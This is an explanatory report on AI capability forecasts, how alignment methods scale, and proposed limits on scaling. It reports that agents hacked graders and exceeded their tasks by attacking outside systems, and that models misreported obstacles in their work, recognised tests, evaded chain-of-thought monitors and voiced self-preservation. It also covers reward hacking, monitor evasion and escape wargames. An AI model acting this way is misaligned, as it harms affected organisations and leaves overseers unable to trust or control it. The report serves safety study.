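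The speedup is hard to see in released models alone, where Anthropic's progress could be described as a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise the same pace as before. METR's estimate reaches 1.9 when it includes unreleased models that score higher than any on sale. Anthropic's published estimates were lower. According to Rodriguez, the company's August risk report said its models had not reached two years of progress in one year, a threshold at which it has promised stronger security and monitoring. The documents published with two later models, Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, gave speedups of at least 1.5 and about 1.7.

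METR tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. If Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one. But METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warns that the pace from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration.

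Staff gave much higher estimates in informal polls, saying the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even if they were right, the company as a whole would speed up far less. Suppose AI makes half of the work 12 times faster and leaves the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, unchanged. The total time falls to 0.5 + 0.5 / 12 = 0.54 of what it was, so overall progress is 1.85 times as fast. Progress can't get much faster than that unless AI speeds up the other half too.

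METR found no clear bottleneck in compute, data or algorithms that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic redacted the analysis. Mother Jones reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

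METR concluded that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, growth in horizons can't speed up unless growth in compute does. Both could be partly right despite the apparent conflict, because the model also counts compute used for experiments, while METR's statement covers only training. An AI company that runs many more agents and experiments uses more compute for research, even if its training runs grow no faster than before. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Published figures for experimental compute would help to distinguish between METR's account and the model's.

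OpenAI's data on its own researchers show where AI help is still weak. The agents' success rates in the autumn of 2026, as given by *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, were:

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
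| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing software that serves models to users | 25% |

Developers need environments to extend RL to new kinds of task, so the weakness there matters. People also supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although some pretraining researchers had worked out solutions with an agent. In September, OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent use, and set March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher.

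### Algorithms that need scale

Suppose AI does take over all the research. Progress could then become explosive with a fixed stock of chips, if each improvement in algorithms made the AI researchers effective enough to find the next one faster. Davidson describes the condition with a single ratio:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research input

If r is above 1, progress accelerates, and in his illustration it takes off within five to eight months of full automation. If r is below 1, progress slows because of diminishing returns.

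Past data may make r look too high. Some new algorithms work best in large training runs, and companies measured the gains from them while compute was growing. A company with fixed compute would miss part of those gains. In Davidson's made-up example, a 2026 model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP performs as well as the 2025 algorithms would with 10^26, so the new algorithms seem to be 3.3 times as efficient. If the company uses the new algorithms to train a smaller model with 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 algorithms would need only 2.5 × 10^25 to match it, so the gain at fixed compute is 2.5 times.

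Growth rates depend on logarithms, and log(2.5) / log(3.3) is about 0.76, so r falls by about a quarter. An estimate of 1.5 would become 1.14, still above the threshold, while an estimate of 1.2 would become 0.91, below it. Davidson expects the effect to be small, since companies probably measure their algorithms every few months, and compute grows little in that time. He is guessing about unpublished methods, but a company could settle the question with the smaller training run he describes, and he asks companies to publish such data.

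### Real work lags behind the benchmarks

Naam accepts that benchmark scores are rising exponentially but denies that AI's performance on real work is keeping pace. He estimates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, using figures the companies published about their own staff. Estimates based on the capabilities index are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. METR had expected a gap of up to ten times, because an expert who knows a project works much faster than a newcomer. The remaining gap suggests that real jobs are also harder for AI in other ways.

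A fixed 33-fold gap would only postpone the date by about 20 months, the time needed for five doublings at four months each. Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is growing, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

OpenAI's success rates for March and October (23% and 46% on jobs of two to four hours, 13% and 35% on jobs of four to eight) allow a rough check. An S-shaped curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through the middle of the two ranges, gives these horizons:

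| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At a 50% success rate, AI performance on real work is improving almost as fast as on METR's benchmark, but at 80% it has barely improved. The 80% figures in the second row are much less certain because they extend the curve to jobs far shorter than those in the data, though the October figure agrees with Naam's.

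The difference may arise because some jobs fail for reasons that have little to do with their length, such as unclear instructions or broken tools. If 15% of jobs fail in this way, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Better models would then lengthen the 50% horizon quickly and the 80% horizon slowly. Naam adjusts his estimate for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, but nobody knows how large the adjustment should be. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have started giving agents different jobs as the models improved. If they chose harder ones, the true pace is faster than either row shows.

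### Where the forecasts part

The most alarmed forecasters base their forecasts on benchmarks and on AI speeding up research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and was lead author of its scenario *AI 2027*, moved his dates later after publishing it. But in November 2026 he concluded that an intelligence explosion would happen "in 2027 after all", Mother Jones reports. Cotra, whose median in 2020 was three decades away, said some of the evidence, taken naively, implied extreme superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from Anthropic's data on automation and found that the company's research would be almost completely automated by the end of 2027, according to Mowshowitz.

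METR's result had surprised people who follow the field closely. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. So a change of view was reasonable, but most of the evidence behind the larger figure is still secret.

The next table shows how much the forecast date for reaching a horizon of about a working month changes with the assumptions. The dates in the rows for Whitfill and colleagues come from their paper, and the others come from the doubling formula.

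| Assumptions | Present horizon | Doubling time | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's updated tasks, 50% success | 40 hours | 4 months | mid-2027 |
| Benchmark tasks, 80% success, estimated from the index | 9 hours | 4 months | spring 2028 |
| Real jobs at OpenAI, 50% success | 2.2 hours | 5 months | spring 2029 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 50%, old trend continues | | 7 months | 2029 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 50%, compute slows after 2028 | | 7 months, then longer | 2033 |
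| Real jobs at OpenAI, 80% success | 16 minutes | 19 months | 2041 |

None of these rows includes a further speedup from AI. If research moved twice as fast from now on, the date in the third row would move from spring 2029 to early 2028. Larger token budgets would also make the benchmark dates earlier.

A slowdown in compute after 2028 would greatly change the dates in the later rows but not those in the first two. It would give alignment researchers extra years only if AI is still well short of the dangerous level by then. Dates based on benchmarks and dates based on real work differ by about two years at 50% success. At 80%, they differ by more than a decade, mostly because of a doubling time estimated from two months of data from one company.

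The right success rate depends on the danger. An attacker who can try again after each failure needs far less than 80%, and so does a company that can easily check an agent's research and discard the failures. Handing over a research programme without close supervision requires much more reliability. For the first two cases, spring 2029 is the most defensible starting point, because that forecast is based on real work and a success rate within the range OpenAI measured. The date would be too late if AI speeds up research as much as METR estimates, or if attacks are more like METR's benchmark tasks than research jobs are.

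## 2022 to 2026: whether alignment methods improve with the same compute

A forecast such as spring 2029 would be less worrying if alignment improved with compute as fast as capability does, because each stronger model would come with methods good enough to align it. Some methods do improve. Larger reward models are harder to exploit, longer reasoning often makes a model harder to attack, and AI agents can already reduce failures that a benchmark measures. But in tests, weak models usually fail to oversee much stronger ones, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

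### Rewards learned from preferences

When no program can check an answer, developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict those choices. They then use the model's scores as the reward in RL. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, beyond some point higher scores no longer mean better answers.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured where that point lies. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of answers instead. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept rising.

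They expressed the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave at the start. The gold score followed one of two formulas:

- choosing the best of n answers: gold score = d × (α − β × d)
- RL: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. In the first formula, the score peaks at d = α / 2β, and the gain is gone at twice that distance. Halving β doubles both the peak score and the distance to the peak. Because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, if the best number of answers was 1,000, halving β would raise it to about 50 billion.

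In RL, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so a developer can make the reward safer by using more compute. The size of the model being trained hardly mattered. When Gao and colleagues replaced a 1.2-billion-parameter model with a 6-billion-parameter one, the divergence at which the gold score peaked and the gap between proxy and gold scores both stayed almost the same. This is mildly good news, though both models were far weaker than today's, and a gold model can't reproduce the mistakes that human judges make. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

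Preference data is a tighter limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper bound on the improvement in true reward:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, and p is the share of those answers that suit a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't help and may do harm. In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter model stood in for people, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The predicted pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

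Going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would raise the bound by only 8% if every answer suited every prompt, and by 17% if one answer in a thousand did. RL can quickly use up the divergence that the data can support. In the runs by Gao and colleagues, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps when nothing limited it, so ten times as many steps would multiply it by about 100. Ten times as many comparisons would add only about 2.3 to the divergence the data can support. Developers may do better by collecting new comparisons on the model's latest answers, because the theory assumes that they choose the pairs in advance.

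### Reward hacking during longer RL

Newer experiments train models with RL against flawed graders to see what the models learn. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied training in which a verifier checks each answer against a list of criteria. A panel of reference judges rechecked the criteria the verifier had newly credited. The share the panel rejected rose by about 25 percentage points during training, and the rise was similar for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

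Larger models still earned higher scores from the panel. Training to the end instead of stopping at the best point lowered the true score by less than 2%. The verifier was becoming unreliable for judging new improvements before the answers as a whole got noticeably worse. The training reward rose steadily, so a developer watching only that measure would have seen no sign of the problem.

Size did help in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where larger models working with images and text hacked the reward less, and a better reward reduced hacking further. But a 32-billion-parameter model with the improved reward and clean data still hacked on 11.9% of tasks. A model that hacks this often is not safe to leave unsupervised, and later training could reinforce the hacking.

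*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that training through debate reduces reward hacking when an AI model supplies the feedback. It also found that training on only a fifth of the prompts sped up the training dynamics and made the results generalise worse, so a small set of exploitable tasks could do more harm than its size suggests. *SimHack* (2026) predicts, before RL starts, when hacking will begin. Its predictions carried over to other model sizes, learning rates and numbers of attempts per prompt, so developers can use it to compare training plans, although it doesn't reproduce every detail of a full run.

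These results suggest that reward hacking depends more on how strongly RL optimizes against a grader than on the size of the model. That is a problem when developers increase RL compute tenfold within a generation, because the graders have to improve as well. Larger reward models help, but the benefit of adding human comparisons grows very slowly.

### When the overseer is weaker

Human judgement eventually falls short if models become better than people at the work. One proposal, called scalable oversight, is to have trusted weaker models supervise stronger ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested how this works as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini", and gave every model a separate Elo rating for each role. The Guard's chance of winning is:

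p = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini rating − Guard rating) / 400))

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. Skill at a game should stay flat until a model is able enough to play at all, then rise in a straight line, and level off once further ability no longer helps. A simple counting game showed all three stages. The four oversight games gave mostly straight or flat lines. From these lines, they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini were 400 points ahead in general ability.

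| Game | The Guard's task | Who gains more from general ability? | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | decide which of two debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Mafia | identify the hidden culprit in a group | Guard | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | spot a hidden malicious function in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | Guard | 9.4% |

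The figure for debate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. In the other games, the Guard fails about nine times in ten. These estimates already assume the best use of intermediate models, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next.

Intermediate models help only if the task favours the Guard. Suppose each point of general ability adds one point of skill on both sides. If equally able players are evenly matched, a single step across a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time. Each of two 200-point steps succeeds 24% of the time, but both have to succeed, so the overall chance is only 6%. If the Guard instead has a 400-point advantage between equally able players, a single step succeeds 50% of the time, and the chance that both smaller steps succeed is 58%. Developers should therefore look for forms of oversight in which catching bad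 behaviour is much easier than hiding it.

The table is also encouraging for three games, where raising both players' general ability by the same amount would help the Guard if the linear trends continue. Backdoor Code is the exception, which matters because programming is the work that AI companies are automating fastest. But stronger Houdinis did better in that game mainly because more of their backdoors worked. They were no better at getting a working backdoor past the Guard, so the Houdini's advantage may stop growing once every model can write one that works.

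The percentages from these games are weak evidence about how often real oversight would fail, because the researchers told the models to deceive, many of the backdoors would be obvious to a human programmer, and acting out an escape in a story differs from carrying one out. The games better support the finding that successful oversight depends on the capability gap between the overseer and the model it oversees. That gap grows if developers keep improving their newest model faster than they can establish that an overseer is trustworthy.

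More frequent generations of AI raise the risk of losing control within a given period. If each generation has a 10% chance of escaping control permanently, the chance of keeping control falls below half after seven generations. That takes seven years at one generation a year, but only a little over two years at one every four months.

### Longer reasoning and resistance to attack

Extra inference compute might help an aligned model stay aligned when someone tries to make it misbehave. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They changed only how long the models reasoned and gave them no special training against the attacks. The attackers' success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned longer in many tests, including ones in which a web page contained instructions meant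 to mislead the model. Larger pretraining runs had brought little improvement against such attacks.

Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview break OpenAI's content rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, 22.6 at the highest, and about 16 at each level in between. Attacks that had worked at other levels succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Each average comes from only 20 successes, so it is uncertain by about a fifth. Even if these averages are accurate, doubling the number of attempts needed is a modest gain when an automated attacker can keep trying.

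Longer reasoning also did little when the rule was ambiguous, because it can help a model apply a clear rule but can't resolve what its developers left unsettled. On requests for information with both harmful and harmless uses, an automated attacker kept finding versions the model could reasonably answer.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes models worse. In one task, the model reads that someone has an apple and an orange, followed by irrelevant maths, and must say how many fruits there are. When the researchers asked for more reasoning, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. In a prediction task, longer reasoning shifted models from sensible assumptions to misleading patterns, but giving them a few worked examples largely fixed this.

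The most dramatic result is harder to interpret. Gema and colleagues set no reasoning budget for DeepSeek's R1, took five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. When a question contained five distractions, accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. The drop did not appear when the researchers set the reasoning budget themselves. R1 may have written more because its reasoning had already gone wrong, in which case the extra length did not cause the error.

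They also asked the models about safety-related attitudes. Most models gave similar answers however long they reasoned, but Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in self-preservation when it reasoned for longer. Such statements are weak evidence of how a model would act, but they show that a test with short reasoning can miss an attitude that appears with longer reasoning, just as a small token budget can hide an ability. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

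The two sets of results are compatible because the tests differed. Zaremba and colleagues mostly gave their models a clear rule to apply, so longer reasoning provided more chances to detect that an attack conflicted with it. Gema and colleagues planted misleading information, which the model had more chances to use when it reasoned for longer. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra inference compute adds more robustness to models that are already robust. Extra inference compute therefore amplifies the benefit of good training but can't replace that training.

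Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, confirmed that more inference compute made smaller open-weight models more robust, but found that it made them less robust when outsiders could see the intermediate reasoning. This is likely because a long chain of thought can contain harmful material even when the final answer doesn't. Hiding the reasoning from users reduces that risk, as long as the developer's own monitors can still read it.

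### Reading the chain of thought

A model's chain of thought can reveal that it is cheating even if its final answer looks fine. Monitorability is how reliably a person or another model can detect misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought. More compute lets a developer monitor more of a model's work, but this is useful only if the chain of thought continues to show what the model is doing.

OpenAI has studied a related property called controllability, a model's ability to shape its chain of thought on request. A model that can't do this is probably also bad at hiding its reasoning from a monitor. In two families of open-weight models, larger models were somewhat more controllable, though the increase tapered off at larger sizes. Controllability fell quickly with more post-training, the stage that includes RL, and with longer reasoning. On this evidence, larger models should be slightly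 harder to monitor, while more RL and inference compute should make monitoring easier. But a model with low controllability could still leave something important out of its reasoning.

GPT-6 Astra did not follow the hopeful part of that pattern. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors. The model's documentation, quoted in The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability at most output lengths, so letting Astra write more does not make up for the loss.

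OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. It was harder to mislead with instructions hidden in web pages and files. But if the flags depended partly on reading the model's reasoning, some of the drop could come from Astra revealing less in it. OpenAI is adding monitors to all external use of Astra with tools, which takes significant compute, and says the results show that auditing a model needs to go beyond its chain of thought.

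Scale may not be the main cause of the decline. Fortune (2026) describes concern over Astra's reported use of a looped transformer, a design that runs the same layers several times so the model can compute more without writing more text. The experts it interviewed worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until a model's reasoning became unreadable. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. A developer could choose a more readable design, but competition will make that choice harder if the opaque one gives more capability for the same compute.

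### AI agents as alignment researchers

If AI systems can speed up pretraining research, they might also speed up alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures to fix in small open-weight models. The failures were sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealed uncertainty.

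Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received scores on three to five benchmarks. The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark does not improve. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions, and a method failed if it significantly reduced the model's general abilities. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

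Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, from 28 people with an average of two and a half years of experience in AI safety research. For all seven, the agents found a better method than the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve the results.

The comparison favored the agents. Each person had up to eight hours to write a proposal and never saw how it performed, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and learned from every result. Since there were only about four human ideas per failure, the agents' best method would probably have beaten the best human one even if their ideas were no better on average. For normally distributed scores, the best of 150 is about 1.6 standard deviations above the best of four. Chen and colleagues say that they don't consider it a direct comparison,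 and that researchers at the leading companies might have produced stronger ideas.

The practical advantage is still large. At about $4 an hour each, five agents running for 48 hours cost around $960 in model use, less than the $1,200 that one person would earn in eight hours. But the agents' ideas varied little. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods used the same basic technique, taken from earlier published work. In a single test without the literature review, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%. So they seem very good at refining what people have already discovered, which helps less with a failure nobody has studied.

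In a further test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best result, which used only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on an automated behavioural audit. The released model scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. However, Sonnet 5 had been improving its data against the same kind of audit, and the early version had already received some alignment training. The two models were also only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about seven weeks of progress at 14 points a year. The experiment shows that a model can help align a slightly stronger one on known problems, but it provides little evidence about larger capability gaps.

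Monitors confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), most often by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. The agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so a more determined agent might evade the monitors more often.

Honest agents could also make mistakes that nobody notices. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research have no clear test of success and are hard for people to supervise. The research could then look convincing but contain systematic errors, leading a developer to wrongly conclude that its next model was safe. Chen and colleagues avoided most of this problem by choosing failures that benchmarks can measure, so their work doesn't test the argument.

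The time each test takes is another limit. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and Chen and colleagues warn that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability. If each test took three days instead of half an hour, five agents working in parallel would need three months to try 150 methods. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it would grow by nearly 70% in that time.

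Pachocki, writing for OpenAI, reaches a similar conclusion. He expects AI to contribute significantly to alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough for developers to safely use all the acceleration AI could bring to pretraining. He wants developers to reach a milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, before they exceed the limits he proposes. His forecast is an informed judgement, not based on measurements of the rate of progress in either field. There is good reason to expect alignment to lag, though, because an agent improving pretraining can test most ideas by whether they lower the loss, whereas an agent working on alignment has a comparable score only for failures that someone has already learned to measure.

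### Which methods keep pace

Compute helps most with behaviour that developers can specify and test. Developers can use it to train larger reward models, let a model think longer about a clear rule, and have agents search for better training methods. These gains can be fast, and Astra's improvement over Sol suggests that frontier models benefit too. But the gains also take deliberate investment, because a company can't use the same chips for monitoring or alignment experiments and for training or selling its next model.

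Methods for discovering whether a model has a hidden flaw are becoming less effective. Chain-of-thought monitoring is already less reliable in at least one frontier model. Supervision by a weaker model works badly when the supervised model is much more capable, although better-designed tasks might change that. This is the more serious side of the imbalance, because developers need these methods to check whether their other alignment work has succeeded. If the methods weaken while benchmark scores improve, a developer could become more confident in its models despite having weaker evidence that they are aligned.

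## 2023 to 2026: deadlines for alignment and limits on scaling

If alignment research is falling behind, developers can try to speed it up or slow their models' progress. From 2023 to 2025, the leading companies mostly promised to speed up alignment research. OpenAI and Anthropic each set a 2027 deadline for better methods. In 2026, after their agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests, both companies delayed some models and began to propose limits on scaling. Most of these limits would give alignment research less extra time than they seem to, because they restrict one route to greater capability and leave others open.

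### Deadlines taken from forecasts

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. It gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. OpenAI believed that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and that people could not reliably supervise it. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it with large amounts of compute. OpenAI promised the project 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023.

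OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, in May 2024, when Sutskever and Leike both left. Leike complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune reported soon afterwards that the team had never received the promised compute. The promise covered only a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by 2023. If the company's total compute grew 4.5-fold a year, about as fast as the compute used in frontier training runs, the promised amount would be 1% of the total after two years and 0.05% after four.

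The plan also relied on AI that may not exist in time. It needed an automated alignment researcher well before the July 2027 deadline, but OpenAI's current target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. Chen and colleagues showed that agents can already do part of the job, though only for failures that a benchmark can measure.

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted interpretability research to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. This research tries to work out what is happening inside a model. He chose that date because he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist by 2026 or 2027, and that people should not build such systems without understanding how they work. He expected researchers to have something like a full brain scan for models within five to ten years, but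 worried that AI was advancing too fast to allow even that much time.

Google DeepMind set no deadline in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, also from April 2025. It assumed that developers would keep scaling up roughly the same methods, that AI would not stop at human ability, and that very capable systems were plausible by 2030. Because the date was so uncertain, the company favoured "anytime" methods, which developers could put into use quickly when needed. It also assumed that capability would not jump far ahead of the compute and research that went into it, which would give developers a chance to find problems in slightly weaker systems first. This assumption holds well for pretraining loss but less well for abilities that smaller models almost never show. An anytime plan also does not specify when a company should stop and wait.

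### When capability came first

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how they attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Anthropic had similar but less severe incidents. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) described the leading companies as "sort of paused". They had no formal agreement, but both had held models back, and OpenAI had paused some development of its newest ones.

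OpenAI went further in September and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, links the pause to a series of security incidents. In one, an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed within what users had authorised and how it reported on its own work. OpenAI later resumed training with the models cut off from the internet, which makes another escape harder but doesn't change what the models would do if they regained access.

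GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, nearly two months after OpenAI gave up on GPT-6.1. The results in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which Mowshowitz quotes on his blog thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, were mixed:

- On most alignment tests, it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra.
- It was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on its work.
- It showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested.
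- In some tests, it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought.
- It was the first model OpenAI had released that met the company's "High" threshold for the ability to improve AI.

Two months of extra work therefore produced a model that OpenAI was willing to release. But GPT-6.2 was still worse than GPT-6 at reporting, and poor reporting was one of the reasons OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores on alignment tests mean OpenAI is losing ground, since the tests become more misleading as models learn to recognise them. This is plausible, although nobody knows how large the effect is. He accepts that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they see both a model's reasoning and its actions.

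Without citing an incident, Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to better protect the model's parameters and improve alignment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, mainly from the RL, pretraining and inference teams, and that over 100 more are following.

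If all progress stopped for six weeks and time horizons otherwise doubled every four months, horizons at any later date would be about a fifth shorter than without the pause. The real effect is probably smaller, because Anthropic's smaller research projects continue and the delay applies only to pretraining. Moving the staff may matter more, since it both slows capability work and adds people to safety work.

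### Four proposed limits

These delays were one-off decisions, but several people have proposed rules that would tie further scaling to progress on safety. Pachocki made his proposal for OpenAI on 22 November. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, then set out five principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), two of which would limit progress directly. The strictest proposal is a treaty drafted by the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Ruiloba Portilla analysed it during a fellowship there.

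| Proposal | What it would restrict | Until when | Time it is meant to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss limit (Pachocki) | going below an agreed loss | developers reach a stated milestone in monitoring | not stated |
| Waiting period (Amodei) | using a much more capable new model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days have passed, or longer if an agency decides | part of "an extra year or two" |
| Capability thresholds (Amodei) | training or deploying models above a set level of ability | safety and security have improved to match | part of "an extra year or two" |
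| Compute limits (MIRI's team) | training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 | superintelligence can be developed safely | not stated |

Amodei thinks an "extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. He doesn't calculate how much of that time each measure would provide.

### A limit on loss

Larger training runs, better algorithms and better data all lower the loss, so a limit on loss would cover all three. A developer can also predict a model's loss before training it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, so it would know if a planned run was going to fall below the limit.

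But the limit would not restrict capability gains from RL and inference compute. If developers had agreed in 2024 not to go below a loss of 0.90 on OpenAI's test, the rule would have blocked GPT-4.5, which had a loss of 0.876, but allowed the more capable o3, which had a loss of 0.902. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their loss, and he wants limits based on other measurements as well.

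He also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range, and how to test their safety cases, by the time anyone first uses such models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If developers had to make one before each large RL run, it would cover much of the training that the loss doesn't reflect. It would cover inference compute only if developers accounted for the largest token budget anyone was likely to use. But much of the evidence for safety cases comes from the tests and monitors that are becoming less reliable, which weakens the cases themselves.

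Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures, because the company measures loss on its own private code. A shared limit would need a shared test, which would have to stay secret so that nobody could train on it. Developers normally want a good score, but a limit could give them a reason to make their loss look worse than it is. A developer could leave most code out of pretraining, report the loss, and then add the code later. To prevent this, evaluators would have to choose when to measure and use several kinds of text. Even so, Amodei has welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, although Anthropic's chief science officer thinks it is a flawed basis for limits.

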